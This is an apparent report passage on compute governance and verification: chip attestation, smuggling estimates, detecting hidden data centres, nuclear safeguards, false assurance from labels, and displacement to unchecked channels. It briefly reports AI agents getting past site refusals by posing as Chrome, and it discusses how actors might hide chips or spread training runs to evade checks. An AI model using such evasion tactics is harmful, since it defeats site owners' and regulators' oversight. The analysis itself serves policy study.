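Suppose manufacturers have produced 10 million chips, owners have retired none of them, and 95% attest. The remaining 500,000 are unaccounted for. Give each a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, about that of an H100, and suppose it achieves 40% of its peak for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Together the chips perform:

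500,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10^27 operations

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The unaccounted-for chips could perform about 17 times that many. About 29,000 of these chips could reach the threshold in 100 days, and about 8,000 could reach it in a year. More than 99.7% of the 10 million chips would have to attest to leave fewer than 29,000 unaccounted for.

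The calculation gives an upper limit because it assumes that one actor controls all 500,000 chips and can connect them well enough to train a single model. In practice, the remainder would be scattered among many owners. SB 53 uses 10^26 to decide which developers have extra duties, not to mark the point at which a model becomes dangerous. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) favour limits of this kind because people can measure computation objectively, but they warn that better algorithms will make any fixed number obsolete. If a new training method halved the computation needed for a given model, about 14,500 chips could do the work of 29,000, and coverage would have to exceed 99.85%.

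Small errors in the production figure also have a large effect on the remainder, because it is the difference between two large numbers. If the estimate of 10 million could be off by 2% either way, the remainder could be anywhere from 300,000 to 700,000 chips. Retirement figures add further error if owners report chips as scrapped when they have sold them.

Most of the chips that don't attest may be harmless. Some are too old to attest, some are on private networks with no outside connection, and some are still in boxes. The ceiling given earlier for a missing credential, q/(1 − s), applies here too. If 1% of all chips (q) are held by actors forbidden to have them and 95% of all chips (s) attest, at most 20% of the unattested chips are forbidden ones. A shop judging one unsigned visitor needs only a probability like this. A government worried about a secret training run also needs the total,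 because if 500,000 chips are unattested, as many as 100,000 of them could be forbidden ones.

If attestation covers only the identity and location of 9.5 million chips, a checker knows where they are but not whether some of them are breaking a limit on training. Checking that requires what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done and lets a verifier test it, for example by repeating some of the declared work. The data centre then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. A data centre with 10,000 of the chips in the example has 24 million chip-hours in 100 days. If verifiers confirm 90% of them, the rest would allow about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, which is far below 10^26, although 29 such data centres could reach that total by combining their unconfirmed chip-hours.

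A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it over the internet. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing, its chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers remotely use American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A chip in Malaysia could truthfully attest to being there while someone in China used it. The US government has begun to treat remote use as a separate problem. Martin reports that new rules in November 2026 require a licence to export advanced chips to those three countries, Indonesia and Brazil.

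### How many chips have gone missing

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that people were smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement of smuggling that NVIDIA had long denied. Huang maintained that NVIDIA had followed the export rules and could not control what happened further along the supply chain. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as saying that the chips reached China through "our customers' customers' customer". Neither article gives the number of chips smuggled.

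The testimony included one good example of a missing credential that carries information. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, bought billions of dollars' worth of NVIDIA chips. Huang said that Megaspeed blocked some of NVIDIA's attempts to inspect its shipments and seemed not to want NVIDIA to look in all the boxes. NVIDIA stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang said NVIDIA had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, though the Justice Department is investigating.

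Megaspeed could have let the inspectors in, and NVIDIA knew this. This is close to the situation in which economists expect silence to count against the silent party, and very different from an unsigned web request. There could still be an innocent reason, such as a promise of confidentiality to a customer. The case also shows a limit of attestation, because chips without power can't respond to a location check. Huang said that chips often stayed boxed at data centres for weeks or months before anyone set them up, so someone has to count them in person.

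In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. A wide range is to be expected because such estimates have to draw on scattered press reports and court cases. If all the chips matched the ones in the example and worked together for 100 days, 10,000 of them would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold in SB 53, and 140,000 would perform 4.8 × 10^26, which is above it.

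Prosecutions can help build a bottom-up estimate of the number of unmonitored chips. In March 2026, according to Sputnik, the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally moving $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China. If the whole sum was spent on servers at $40,000 per chip, the shipments included about 62,000 chips. The price is an assumption and the charges are allegations, but if both are roughly right, this case involved twice as many chips as are needed to perform 10^26 operations in 100 days.

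Adding up known smuggling cases gives a minimum for the number of smuggled chips, since it leaves out shipments that nobody caught. Subtracting attested chips from all chips produced gives a maximum, since the remainder includes old, boxed and disconnected chips that nobody smuggled. At today's level of attestation, the range between the two is too wide to be very useful. Each additional chip that attests lowers the maximum, so partial coverage helps narrow the range even though no smuggler takes part.

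### Finding sites that nobody declared

The account can indicate that chips are missing, but not where they are. Researchers have proposed four main sources of evidence for finding them, whether they are in one hidden data centre or scattered across many sites.

*Supplier records* can track chips from the factory onward. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global registry, a chain of custody that records each transfer, and identity checks on buyers. If the records show that a distributor received 20,000 chips and passed on 17,000, investigators can start by asking that distributor about the other 3,000. Scher and Thiergart recommend concentrating on chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow. Tracking works only from a reliable starting point, so checkers would first have to locate existing chips through owners' reports and inspections,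 or else monitor new ones as they leave the factory.

Power and satellite data can reveal large facilities without the owner's cooperation. An H100 uses around 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. A site with 500,000 of them would need about 700 megawatts, as much as a large power station might supply, and would be hard to build unseen. A site with 5,000 would need 7 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, says that satellites and intelligence work can help a state understand broadly what another has invested in computing and power, but considers these methods of limited use for learning what the computers are doing.

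*Inspections* are the most direct method where a state allows them. Inspectors would count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. Scher and Thiergart say that this could start immediately, without new technology, and that physical access can often make up for technical tools that don't exist yet. Routine visits help keep declared chips in place. But inspectors have to know where to look, so these visits help find undeclared chips only if inspectors may also follow up evidence from elsewhere.

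*Whistleblowers and interviews* draw on the many people who build and run a large data centre. Baker and colleagues consider these methods relatively simple and say they have strong precedents and can cover hidden sites as well as declared ones. Their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. National intelligence agencies can add evidence, but other countries may have trouble verifying it.

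The researchers who propose these methods are cautious about well-hidden sites. Scher and Thiergart write that detecting covert data centres may be difficult, and they expect a state breaking a ban on large training runs to spread the work over many locations. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to train models across distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, which means even small sites need checking. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to their main methods because the images are less robust. They found plausible ways to address every difficulty they identified, but those solutions still need to be tested.

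Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. A state that starts the work only when it needs an agreement would therefore have to rely mostly on inspectors, informants and intelligence.

### Combining imperfect methods

Several weak detection methods can be strong together if they fail for different reasons. Suppose supplier records, power data and whistleblowers each have a 40% chance of exposing a hidden site within a year. If the methods are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so the chance that at least one exposes it is about 78%.

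Assuming that the methods are independent probably overstates the chance of detection, because a state that carefully hides one kind of evidence will probably hide the others carefully too. Suppose half of all hidden sites are well hidden, and each method has a 10% chance of finding one of those and a 70% chance of finding one of the rest. Each method still finds 40% of sites on average, but the three together find only 27% of the well-hidden sites and 97% of the rest, or 62% overall. If the methods always succeeded or failed together, all three would still find only 40%.

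| Relation between the methods | Chance that at least one finds the site |
|---|---|
| Independent | 78% |
| Half of the sites well hidden | 62% |
| Always succeed or fail together | 40% |

This also affects how reassuring it is when a search finds nothing. If a government initially thinks there is a 10% chance that another state has a hidden site, an unsuccessful search with three independent methods should lower its estimate to 2.3%. If half the sites are well hidden, the estimate should fall only to 4%. Nearly all of that 4% is the chance of a well-hidden site, so repeating the same search would achieve much less the second time, and a new kind of evidence would be more useful.

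Baker and colleagues describe their six groups of methods as largely independent because they rely on different things. A flaw in a chip's security, for example, has no effect on how loyal its owner's employees are. But whistleblower programmes and interviews both depend on what staff know and are willing to tell, so a site staffed by a few devoted employees would weaken both. Multiplying the failure rates of all six groups would therefore probably underestimate the chance that they all fail.

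The methods can also inform one another, which the calculation leaves out. Analysts may use a gap in a distributor's records to decide which region's power data to examine, and unusual power use may justify an inspection. The number of unaccounted-for chips also limits how many a hidden site can hold, so the search matters less if that number is 20,000 than if it is 500,000.

### The precedent of nuclear safeguards

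Nuclear inspectors have distinguished between declared and undeclared activity for decades. Under the safeguards agreements that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) developed in the early 1970s, a state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the quantities that enter, leave and remain at each facility. They call any difference "material unaccounted for". As with unaccounted compute, even 1% of the total can be dangerous. A plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb.

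Inspections in Iraq left a larger gap. Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited the nuclear facilities that Iraq had declared and found the declared material in order. After the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, the same site they had been visiting, in buildings their inspections did not cover. The earlier results were accurate for the declared material but gave almost no information about undeclared activity.

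In 1997 the IAEA approved the Model Additional Protocol in response. A state that adopts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and certain exports. Inspectors can visit more places, often with only 24 hours' notice, and can take environmental samples to look for traces of undeclared work. The IAEA also compares the declarations with satellite images, trade data and other information.

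For a state with only the older type of safeguards agreement, the IAEA's annual conclusion is that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. If the state also has an Additional Protocol in force, and the IAEA has found no sign of undeclared material or activities, it can conclude that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. Similarly, a system that checked only declared chips could support conclusions only about those chips, however good its cryptography.

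Chips would be harder to find than nuclear material in one respect, because a training run leaves no chemical trace in the building. Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can pick up on a cotton swab, sometimes years later. Inspectors looking for chips would have to rely more on records, power use and people.

Unmonitored AI chips become less of a concern within several years, because they wear out or fall far behind newer models, whereas plutonium remains usable in weapons for many decades. If every chip made from 2028 onwards attested and owners kept their older ones for about six years, most of the unmonitored stock would be gone by 2034. Until then, governments would have to search for the old chips by other means. They would also need every manufacturer to take part, including those in countries that distrust American attestation. The Additional Protocol is voluntary too.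 More than 140 states have brought one into force, but Iran, whose nuclear programme has worried other governments for over twenty years, stopped applying its protocol in 2021.

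## How partial verification creates false assurance

A verification scheme can work as designed and still lead people to trust the wrong parties. False assurance occurs when the existence of a scheme leads people to trust parties, with or without a credential, more than the evidence supports. It can arise from who obtains the credential, how people read it, or what they conclude about everything that lacks one. Regulators can add to it by treating figures for declared activity as if they covered all activity.

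### When harmful actors want the credential most

A mark of trustworthiness is most useful to people whom nobody would otherwise trust. If the mark is easy to get, harmful actors may seek it more eagerly than harmless ones. Economists call this adverse selection. The standard example is health insurance, which appeals most to people who expect to fall ill.

Suppose that 100 of 2,000 agent operators (5%) are harmful, and that 10% of the harmless operators and 25% of the harmful ones obtain a certificate. Then 190 harmless and 25 harmful operators hold it, so 11.6% of holders are harmful, compared with 4.2% of operators without a certificate (75 of 1,785). A site that gave certificate holders easier access would favour the group almost three times as likely to be harmful.

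Something similar happened with the seals that websites used to display on their registration and checkout pages. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared the membership lists of two certifiers, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, with safety data on about half a million popular sites. The company SiteAdvisor had collected the data using programs that gave each sign-up form a fresh email address, counted the messages that arrived, and installed downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware.

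Of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal, 50 (5.4%) failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for popularity and type of domain, and also among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests. Users could infer almost nothing from a missing seal, since more than 99.8% of sites had none.

TRUSTe disputed the study's assumptions and replied that SiteAdvisor sometimes errs towards rating sites as untrustworthy. The paper discloses that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But harsh tests alone would not explain the result, because SiteAdvisor applied the same tests to sites without a seal. A better objection is that the tests measured things TRUSTe had never promised. Its rules did not limit how many emails a site could send or forbid spyware in downloads.

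None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but by January 2006, 3.4% of its 1,554 certified sites were. Edelman used recent test results for every year, so the rise reflects which sites joined and left, not whether individual sites got worse. Edelman suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, and that less reputable ones could profit from it because users were slow to learn. A website can test whether a seal increases registrations by showing it to a random half of its visitors. Seals can therefore keep selling as long as enough visitors trust them, whether or not that trust is deserved.

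BBBOnLine's privacy seal did not show the same pattern. Three of its 287 sites failed the tests, compared with about seven expected at the average rate. Edelman attributes this to stricter vetting. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and BBBOnLine examined them in detail, while TRUSTe relied mostly on what applicants reported about themselves. However, the difference from uncertified sites is not statistically significant, and the printed estimate for sites with downloads or forms is negative. The evidence that BBBOnLine's sites were no worse than average is therefore stronger than the evidence that they were safer.

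Stricter vetting also kept BBBOnLine small. It had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants and later stopped accepting new ones. Strict vetting can keep out harmless applicants too, and it improves a credential only if it keeps out a larger share of the harmful ones. In the example, an issuer that turned away 20 of the 25 harmful applicants and no harmless ones would cut the harmful share of holders from 11.6% to 2.6%. If the extra work also put off half of the harmless applicants, 95 harmless and 5 harmful operators would hold the certificate. The harmful share would then be 5%, the same as for operators in general, so the certificate would give no information about whether its holder was harmful.

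Issuers may not want to be strict. Edelman points out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that a certifier that charges for each certificate earns nothing by rejecting an applicant. The anchors that would vouch for anonymous bots under Rescorla and Barnes's draft could have the same conflict of interest if they depended on registration fees. Edelman's suggestions include making certifiers liable for careless certification and publishing the complaints they receive.

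Unlike a seal, an agent signature does not certify the operator's character. If harmful operators signed more readily than harmless ones, any site that treated signing as evidence of quality would be making the mistake.

### When people read a narrow claim as a broad one

For decades, browsers showed a padlock beside the address of any page loaded over an encrypted connection. According to Google's explanation, which Chrome Unboxed reproduces, the lock meant third parties could not eavesdrop on the connection or tamper with it. It did not mean that the site was honest. A fraudster who registered a domain resembling a bank's could get a valid certificate for it, and victims would then send their passwords to the fraudster over a secure connection.

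Most people think the browser's lock icon means more than it does. TechSpot reports that Google redesigned the icon in 2016 after research suggested that users misunderstood it. Yet only 11% of participants in Google's 2021 research correctly understood what it meant, according to Thurrott. Researchers have also found that more people click on phishing links or enter passwords on phishing sites when the browser displays a sign of encryption.

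The lock may once have been weak evidence of a serious business. TechSpot reports Google's figures that 14% of the top million sites used encrypted connections in 2013, and that over 95% of the pages Chrome loaded on Windows did by 2023. The first figure counts sites and the second counts page loads, so the comparison is rough. HKCERT's *Google will remove secure website indicators in Chrome 117* quotes Google's statement that "nearly all phishing sites use HTTPS", but gives no exact percentage. If nearly all honest pages and nearly all phishing pages have a lock, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, and seeing one should barely change anybody's opinion of a site.

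Google announced in *An Update on the Lock Icon* (Chromium Blog, 2023) that Chrome would retire the lock, and replaced it with a "tune" icon, a pair of sliders like those on a settings menu. The first of Google's reasons, as Helme lists them in *It's been a really long time coming*, is that the new icon does not imply "trustworthy". Chrome continued to warn users about unencrypted pages. When nearly everyone has a credential, it makes sense to flag only the cases without it, because those are the ones that need attention.

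People also misread the signed records that show where a photograph or video came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which gives its name to the main standard for these records, advises designers to show viewers an item's history so that they can decide how much to trust it. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested how people make that decision by asking 595 people in the US and UK to rate posts in a mock social media feed before and after C2PA information was added.

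Some of the records were incomplete, which can happen when someone edits a picture with a tool that doesn't support the standard. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, participants trusted these posts less and considered them less accurate, even in some cases where this took their judgments further from the truth. They treated a gap in the record as evidence against the content, and a site makes the same mistake if it takes an unverified agent signature as a sign of bad intent.

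The error can also benefit a publisher. *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 6,114 people in the US, UK and Norway saw previews of news articles, some with a provenance label under the picture. The labels increased trust in both the image and the news source, even though participants could not check the records and the researchers had made up some details where the real ones were unavailable. The outlets were real news organisations, and Trattner and colleagues regard the increase as a benefit. But a dishonest outlet could also put accurate labels on its photographs, and the experiment did not test whether readers would trust such an outlet any less.

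The remedy is to write out the claim instead of using a symbol or a word like "verified". A model catalogue could display: "NVIDIA published these files, and nobody has changed them since. The signature does not cover how the model behaves." For an agent, a site's control panel could show "signed with a key published at chatgpt.com" rather than "trusted bot". Exact wording is easy to write, but experience with the padlock suggests that many people will still take it as a general recommendation. It is safest when the reader is a professional who has to act on it, such as an engineer deciding whether to load a model.

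### When labels raise trust in whatever has none

Fact-checkers can examine only a small part of what circulates online. If some false headlines carry a warning, readers may assume that the rest have passed a check. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Implied Truth Effect* by asking 5,271 Americans to rate the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. A control group saw no warnings. For the other participants, 6 of the 12 false headlines carried the notice "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had introduced after the 2016 election.

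On a scale from 0 to 1, the notice lowered the perceived accuracy of the headlines that carried it by 0.032. Headlines without it, both true and false, were rated 0.011 more accurate. Both effects are small, but the unwanted one is about a third as large as the intended one. Pennycook and colleagues asked some participants what a missing notice meant, and 21.5% thought fact-checkers had verified the headline.

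Their second experiment used a more conspicuous warning, the word "FALSE" in red across the picture, and asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. People in the control group said they would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When three quarters of the false headlines had warnings, people said they would consider sharing 16.1% of the false headlines with a warning and 36.2% of those without one.

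Whether such warnings do more good than harm depends on what share of false headlines they cover. A warning reduced sharing of a false headline by 13.7 percentage points, and the absence of a warning increased it by 6.4 points. If these effects stayed the same whatever the share, fact-checkers would have to mark about 32% of false headlines before total sharing of them fell. The real threshold may well be lower, because participants knew that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines, and people told that only 10% had been examined would presumably infer less from a missing warning.

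Some of the extra trust was justified. In the first experiment, half of the headlines in the control group were true, compared with 12 of the 18 unmarked headlines (67%) in the group that saw warnings. Pennycook and colleagues use a Bayesian model to show that a reader who reasons correctly will always trust unmarked headlines somewhat more once others carry warnings. By the same logic, a site that counts a signature as a good sign must suspect unsigned visitors slightly more. Readers go wrong only when they overestimate how many headlines someone has checked.

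Pennycook and colleagues also tested a remedy. When they put "TRUE" on three quarters of the true headlines as well, the implied truth effect disappeared and even reversed slightly, because it was now clear that nobody had checked the unmarked ones. A model hub could likewise show "signature valid", "signature invalid" or "no signature" instead of marking only the failures.

### Tests with labels for AI-generated images

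Labels on AI-generated images indicate how an image was made, not whether the claim beside it is true. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested whether readers distinguish between the two. They showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the US and EU. Half of the images were AI-generated and half were human-made. Half of each kind accompanied true claims, so a label gave no information about whether a claim was true.

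Participants used the labels to judge truth anyway. Compared with a control group that saw no labels, they were more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims that came with AI-generated ones. They were only slightly better at rejecting false claims with AI-generated images, judging them correctly 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it had none. Overall, the participants who saw labels were a little worse at telling true claims from false ones. Unlike the readers of fact-checked headlines, they had no good reason to trust unlabelled posts more. Still, 75.7% of them wanted such labels on real platforms.

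Other experiments have measured whether people think an unlabelled image is authentic, which is closer to what the label is about. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found in two experiments, with 11,044 participants in total, that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, found the same among 877 German Instagram users, who saw six AI-generated and six authentic images. Labelling three of the AI-generated images lowered the perceived authenticity of those three by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised that of the unlabelled images by 0.019.

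That gain is less worrying than it looks, because much of it went to authentic images. Pawelczyk and colleagues analysed authentic images and unlabelled AI-generated images separately. Authentic images gained 0.024, while the AI-generated images gained a statistically insignificant 0.011. They caution that their sample was too small to settle whether the two kinds differ.

*It Works When It Works* found that labelling had almost no overall effect on unlabelled AI-generated images. It attributes this to two opposite effects of labels: they imply that other images are authentic, but they also remind people that fakes exist and make them more sceptical in general. If so, either effect could be the stronger one on a real platform. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Altay and Gilardi's earlier study of AI labels on news headlines also found no spillover to unlabelled headlines.

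People can also believe a label without letting it affect their judgement. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos et al., 2026), 1,601 Americans each read an AI-written message about a public policy. Of those who were told that an AI model or a human expert had written it, 92% believed the label, but the label did not significantly change how accurate they thought the message was or how much it persuaded them. Unlike participants in the image experiments, they each read a single message and had no mixture of labelled and unlabelled items to compare.

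Labels can raise trust in unlabelled material, but the effect is usually small and does not always appear. The evidence is weakest for the case that matters most to a verification scheme, in which people trust an unlabelled fake because other fakes have labels. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) argue for labelling human-made content alongside AI-generated content, much as Pennycook and colleagues labelled true headlines. But most honest photographers don't use C2PA, so their pictures would be in the same unlabelled group as the fakes.

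### What carries over to automated checkers

A program that checks signatures follows written rules, so the effect sizes measured in human readers don't apply to it. A good rule can consistently distinguish "nobody checked" from "passed the check". But the person who writes the rule still has to decide what a missing mark means, and can make the same mistake as a reader by treating unchecked content as if it had passed.

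Suppose a model hub scans for malware and marks every malicious model it finds. Five per cent of its models are malicious, and the scanner makes no errors. A company writes a download tool on the assumption that the hub has scanned 90% of its models, so the tool estimates a 0.5% chance that an unmarked model is malicious. If the hub has scanned only 10%, the chance is 4.5%, almost nine times as high. The tool will repeat this error on every download at every company that uses it. But an engineer who notices the outdated figure can correct it once for everyone, whereas nobody can correct the assumptions of all the readers of a news feed at once.

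Some automated checkers don't follow written rules. For example, a company might ask a language model to judge whether a model is safe based on its description, badges and download count. None of these experiments tested such a checker, and irrelevant badges might influence its judgment.

### When a coverage figure leaves out the undeclared part

A scheme can also falsely reassure institutions. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission endorsed private certifiers such as TRUSTe as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy. Yet only about one in 570 of the popular sites that Edelman later studied had TRUSTe's seal. Even if every certified site had behaved perfectly, regulators would have learned very little about the web as a whole.

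TRUSTe's enforcement record could have misled a regulator too, by suggesting that members almost never broke the rules. According to Edelman, TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years and had concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required any member to change anything. These figures are equally consistent with a certifier that hardly ever checked for violations.

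With AI chips, the problem would come from the choice of denominator. Suppose owners have declared 8 million chips to a regulator, and 7.84 million of them attest. Production records suggest that between 9.5 and 10.5 million chips exist. The regulator could report any of these figures:

| What the figure counts | Calculation, in millions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of declared chips that attest | 7.84 / 8 | 98% |
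| Share of existing chips that attest | 7.84 / 10.5 to 7.84 / 9.5 | 75% to 83% |
| Existing chips that do not attest | 9.5 − 7.84 to 10.5 − 7.84 | 1.66 to 2.66 million |

All three figures are accurate, but a minister who hears "98% coverage" will probably think that 2% of all chips go unchecked, when the true share is about 20%. Reporting the 98% figure also gives owners a reason to conceal chips. If an owner leaves 100,000 chips that don't attest out of its declaration, the figure rises to 99.2%, although the regulator now knows less. The other two figures stay the same.

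A regulator can avoid false assurance by publishing the estimated uncovered share, with its range and the source of the production estimate, next to the headline figure. It should also limit its conclusions to what it has checked, as the IAEA does with declared nuclear material.

There is no reliable total for AI agents. Substituting an available denominator, such as requests from bots registered with a particular company, can overstate the share of agent requests that are signed, because registered bots are the most likely to sign. It is more honest to report only the number of signed requests and name the network that counted them.

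## How checks move activity to unverified channels

Displacement is the movement of activity from checked channels to unchecked ones in response to the checks. It can make a verification scheme look more effective than it is, because the people who run it see harmful activity leave but usually can't see where it goes.

Suppose a company that offers an AI model over the internet starts requiring an identity credential, and 1,000 harmful uses a month disappear from its service. Of these, 600 reappear on models that people download and run on their own computers, where nobody keeps logs or bans repeat offenders. If each does 1.5 times as much harm there, the displaced uses are as harmful as 900 of the original ones, so the credential has prevented the equivalent of only 100 harmful uses a month.

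In general, suppose checks remove D units of harmful activity from the covered channels, a share s of it reappears elsewhere, and each displaced unit does m times the harm it did before. Then:

net reduction in harm = D(1 − sm)

In the example, s is 0.6 and m is 1.5, so only 10% of the apparent gain is real. If m were 2, total harm would rise by 20% of D. The scheme breaks even when s = 1/m, so if displaced activity is twice as harmful, the scheme increases total harm once more than half of the activity moves.

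| Harm per displaced unit (m) | Net reduction if 20% moves | If 60% moves | If 90% moves | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% of D | 40% | 10% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 70% | 10% | −35% | 67% |
| 2 | 60% | −20% | −80% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | −140% | −260% | 25% |

Counting D in units of harm is safer than counting it in incidents, because the most determined actors are also the most likely to move. If 50 of the 1,000 uses cause half the harm, and only those 50 move, s is 5% by incidents but 50% by harm.

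### Why actors move, and what is lost when they do

The share of activity that moves depends mainly on how hard it is to move compared with staying. On the web, moving can take very little effort. Chen and colleagues found that 61% of the refusals their AI agents met when they declared themselves on a university network disappeared when the same program called itself Chrome, as did 69% on a home connection. Training a large model on unmonitored chips is much harder because someone has to obtain and house thousands of them, although smuggling cases suggest that some buyers manage it.

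An expensive or intrusive credential also raises s, as do heavy penalties for being identified. If a site charges every crawler it can identify, a crawler can avoid the charge by hiding its identity. A site that blocks every crawler it can identify gives operators no benefit for identifying themselves honestly.

Activity that moves to an unverified channel becomes more harmful when the move cuts it off from people who could have limited the damage. A site owner who knows which company runs a crawler can ask the company to slow it down, or block it from a few pages that take a lot of computing to serve. If the crawler returns disguised as hundreds of ordinary browsers, the owner doesn't know whom to contact and can't block it as a single visitor. The new channel may also lack moderation and the logs that would help an investigator trace a harmful act.

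But m can also be less than 1. Someone who leaves a closely monitored AI service may have to settle for a weaker model that is less useful for the harmful purpose. In that case the checks reduce harm even if everybody moves.

### Harmless people who move too

Many of those who leave a checked channel are harmless. They may not want to hand over identity documents, or may find the check a nuisance. Because they do no harm, they don't count towards D or s, but they can make the harmful actors who moved with them harder to spot.

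Suppose an unchecked channel has 1,000 users, 100 of them harmful, and new checks elsewhere drive another 100 harmful users there. If nobody else comes, 200 of 1,100 users are harmful, or 18%. If 2,000 harmless users also arrive, 200 of 3,100 are harmful, or 6.5%. In that second case, the number of harmful users has doubled, but their share has fallen from the original 10%. An investigator with time to examine 100 users would expect to find about 6 harmful ones, compared with 18 if only harmful users had moved. A site that blocked the whole channel would turn away 2,900 harmless people.

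A credential that is easy to get and reveals little about its holder keeps more harmless people in the checked channel, so those who leave have fewer people to hide among.

Measurements of displacement rarely separate harmful activity from other activity. If 80% of all activity moves, the share of harmful activity that moves could be higher or lower.

### Age checks on adult websites

The best measurements of how online checks displace activity come from US laws on pornography. Since 2023, 25 states have required adult websites to verify that visitors are at least 18, for example with government identification. Pornhub, the largest such site, introduced age checks in Louisiana and blocked visitors from most of the other states. Its competitor XVideos, which is based in the Czech Republic, kept operating without checks. Researchers can therefore compare a site that complied with one that did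 not.

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, measured how the laws changed Google searches. Because interest might have changed anyway, they used synthetic controls rather than a simple before-and-after comparison. For Louisiana, they looked for a weighted mix of other states whose searches had closely followed Louisiana's in the year before the law. For searches for Pornhub, the mix was about 31% Alabama, 16% Oklahoma, 15% Maryland and 15% Illinois, with smaller shares of six others. The estimated effect was the gap between Louisiana's searches and the mix's after the law took effect. To combine many states whose laws started on different dates, they used a more general version of the method, which estimates the trends that states share.

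They registered their hypotheses and main method in advance, so they could not choose whichever analysis gave the most striking result. Over the three months after the laws took effect, searches changed as follows compared with the synthetic controls:

| Search term | Change |
|---|---|
| Pornhub (compliant) | −51% |
| XVideos (non-compliant) | +48.1% |
| VPN | +23.6% |
| "porn" | +4.3% |

A VPN (virtual private network) sends a user's traffic through a computer elsewhere, so someone in Texas can appear to be in a state without an age-verification law. The journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), gives the same figures for Pornhub, XVideos and VPNs.

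The percentage changes for Pornhub and XVideos can't be compared directly, because Pornhub had about three times as many searches to begin with. For every 300 searches for Pornhub and 100 for XVideos, the estimates imply that Pornhub lost 153 and XVideos gained 48, so s is about 31%. Lang and colleagues likewise put the net fall at roughly two-thirds of the fall for Pornhub alone, though they note that the two sites make up only about 40% of the market.

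Lang and colleagues also ran thousands of variations of the analysis. Searches for Pornhub fell in 98% of them, and searches for VPNs rose in 81%. The exceptions all dated the change from the day a state passed its law, often months before anyone had to comply.

Search data don't measure how many people visited these sites. Searches and visits tend to rise and fall together, with correlations of 0.84 for Pornhub and 0.81 for XVideos, but people can also type an address or use a bookmark. The EFF quotes Pornhub's owner as saying that its traffic in Louisiana fell by about 80%, far more than the estimated fall in searches. A search for "VPN" doesn't show that the person installed one, or what they used it for. The data also don't include people's ages, so they can't show whether the laws achieved their purpose of reducing viewing by children.

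*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) avoids several of these problems by using browsing records from about 550,000 computers and phones. The data record each device's home location separately from its network address, so a visit through a VPN still counts towards the device's home state. The study compares devices in states where Pornhub had shut down with devices in states where it hadn't, or hadn't yet.

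Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 leading adult sites, 50 were on sites that never complied. Another 30 continued on compliant sites, which Brown and colleagues attribute to VPNs. Ten moved from compliant to non-compliant sites, and only the remaining 10 stopped.

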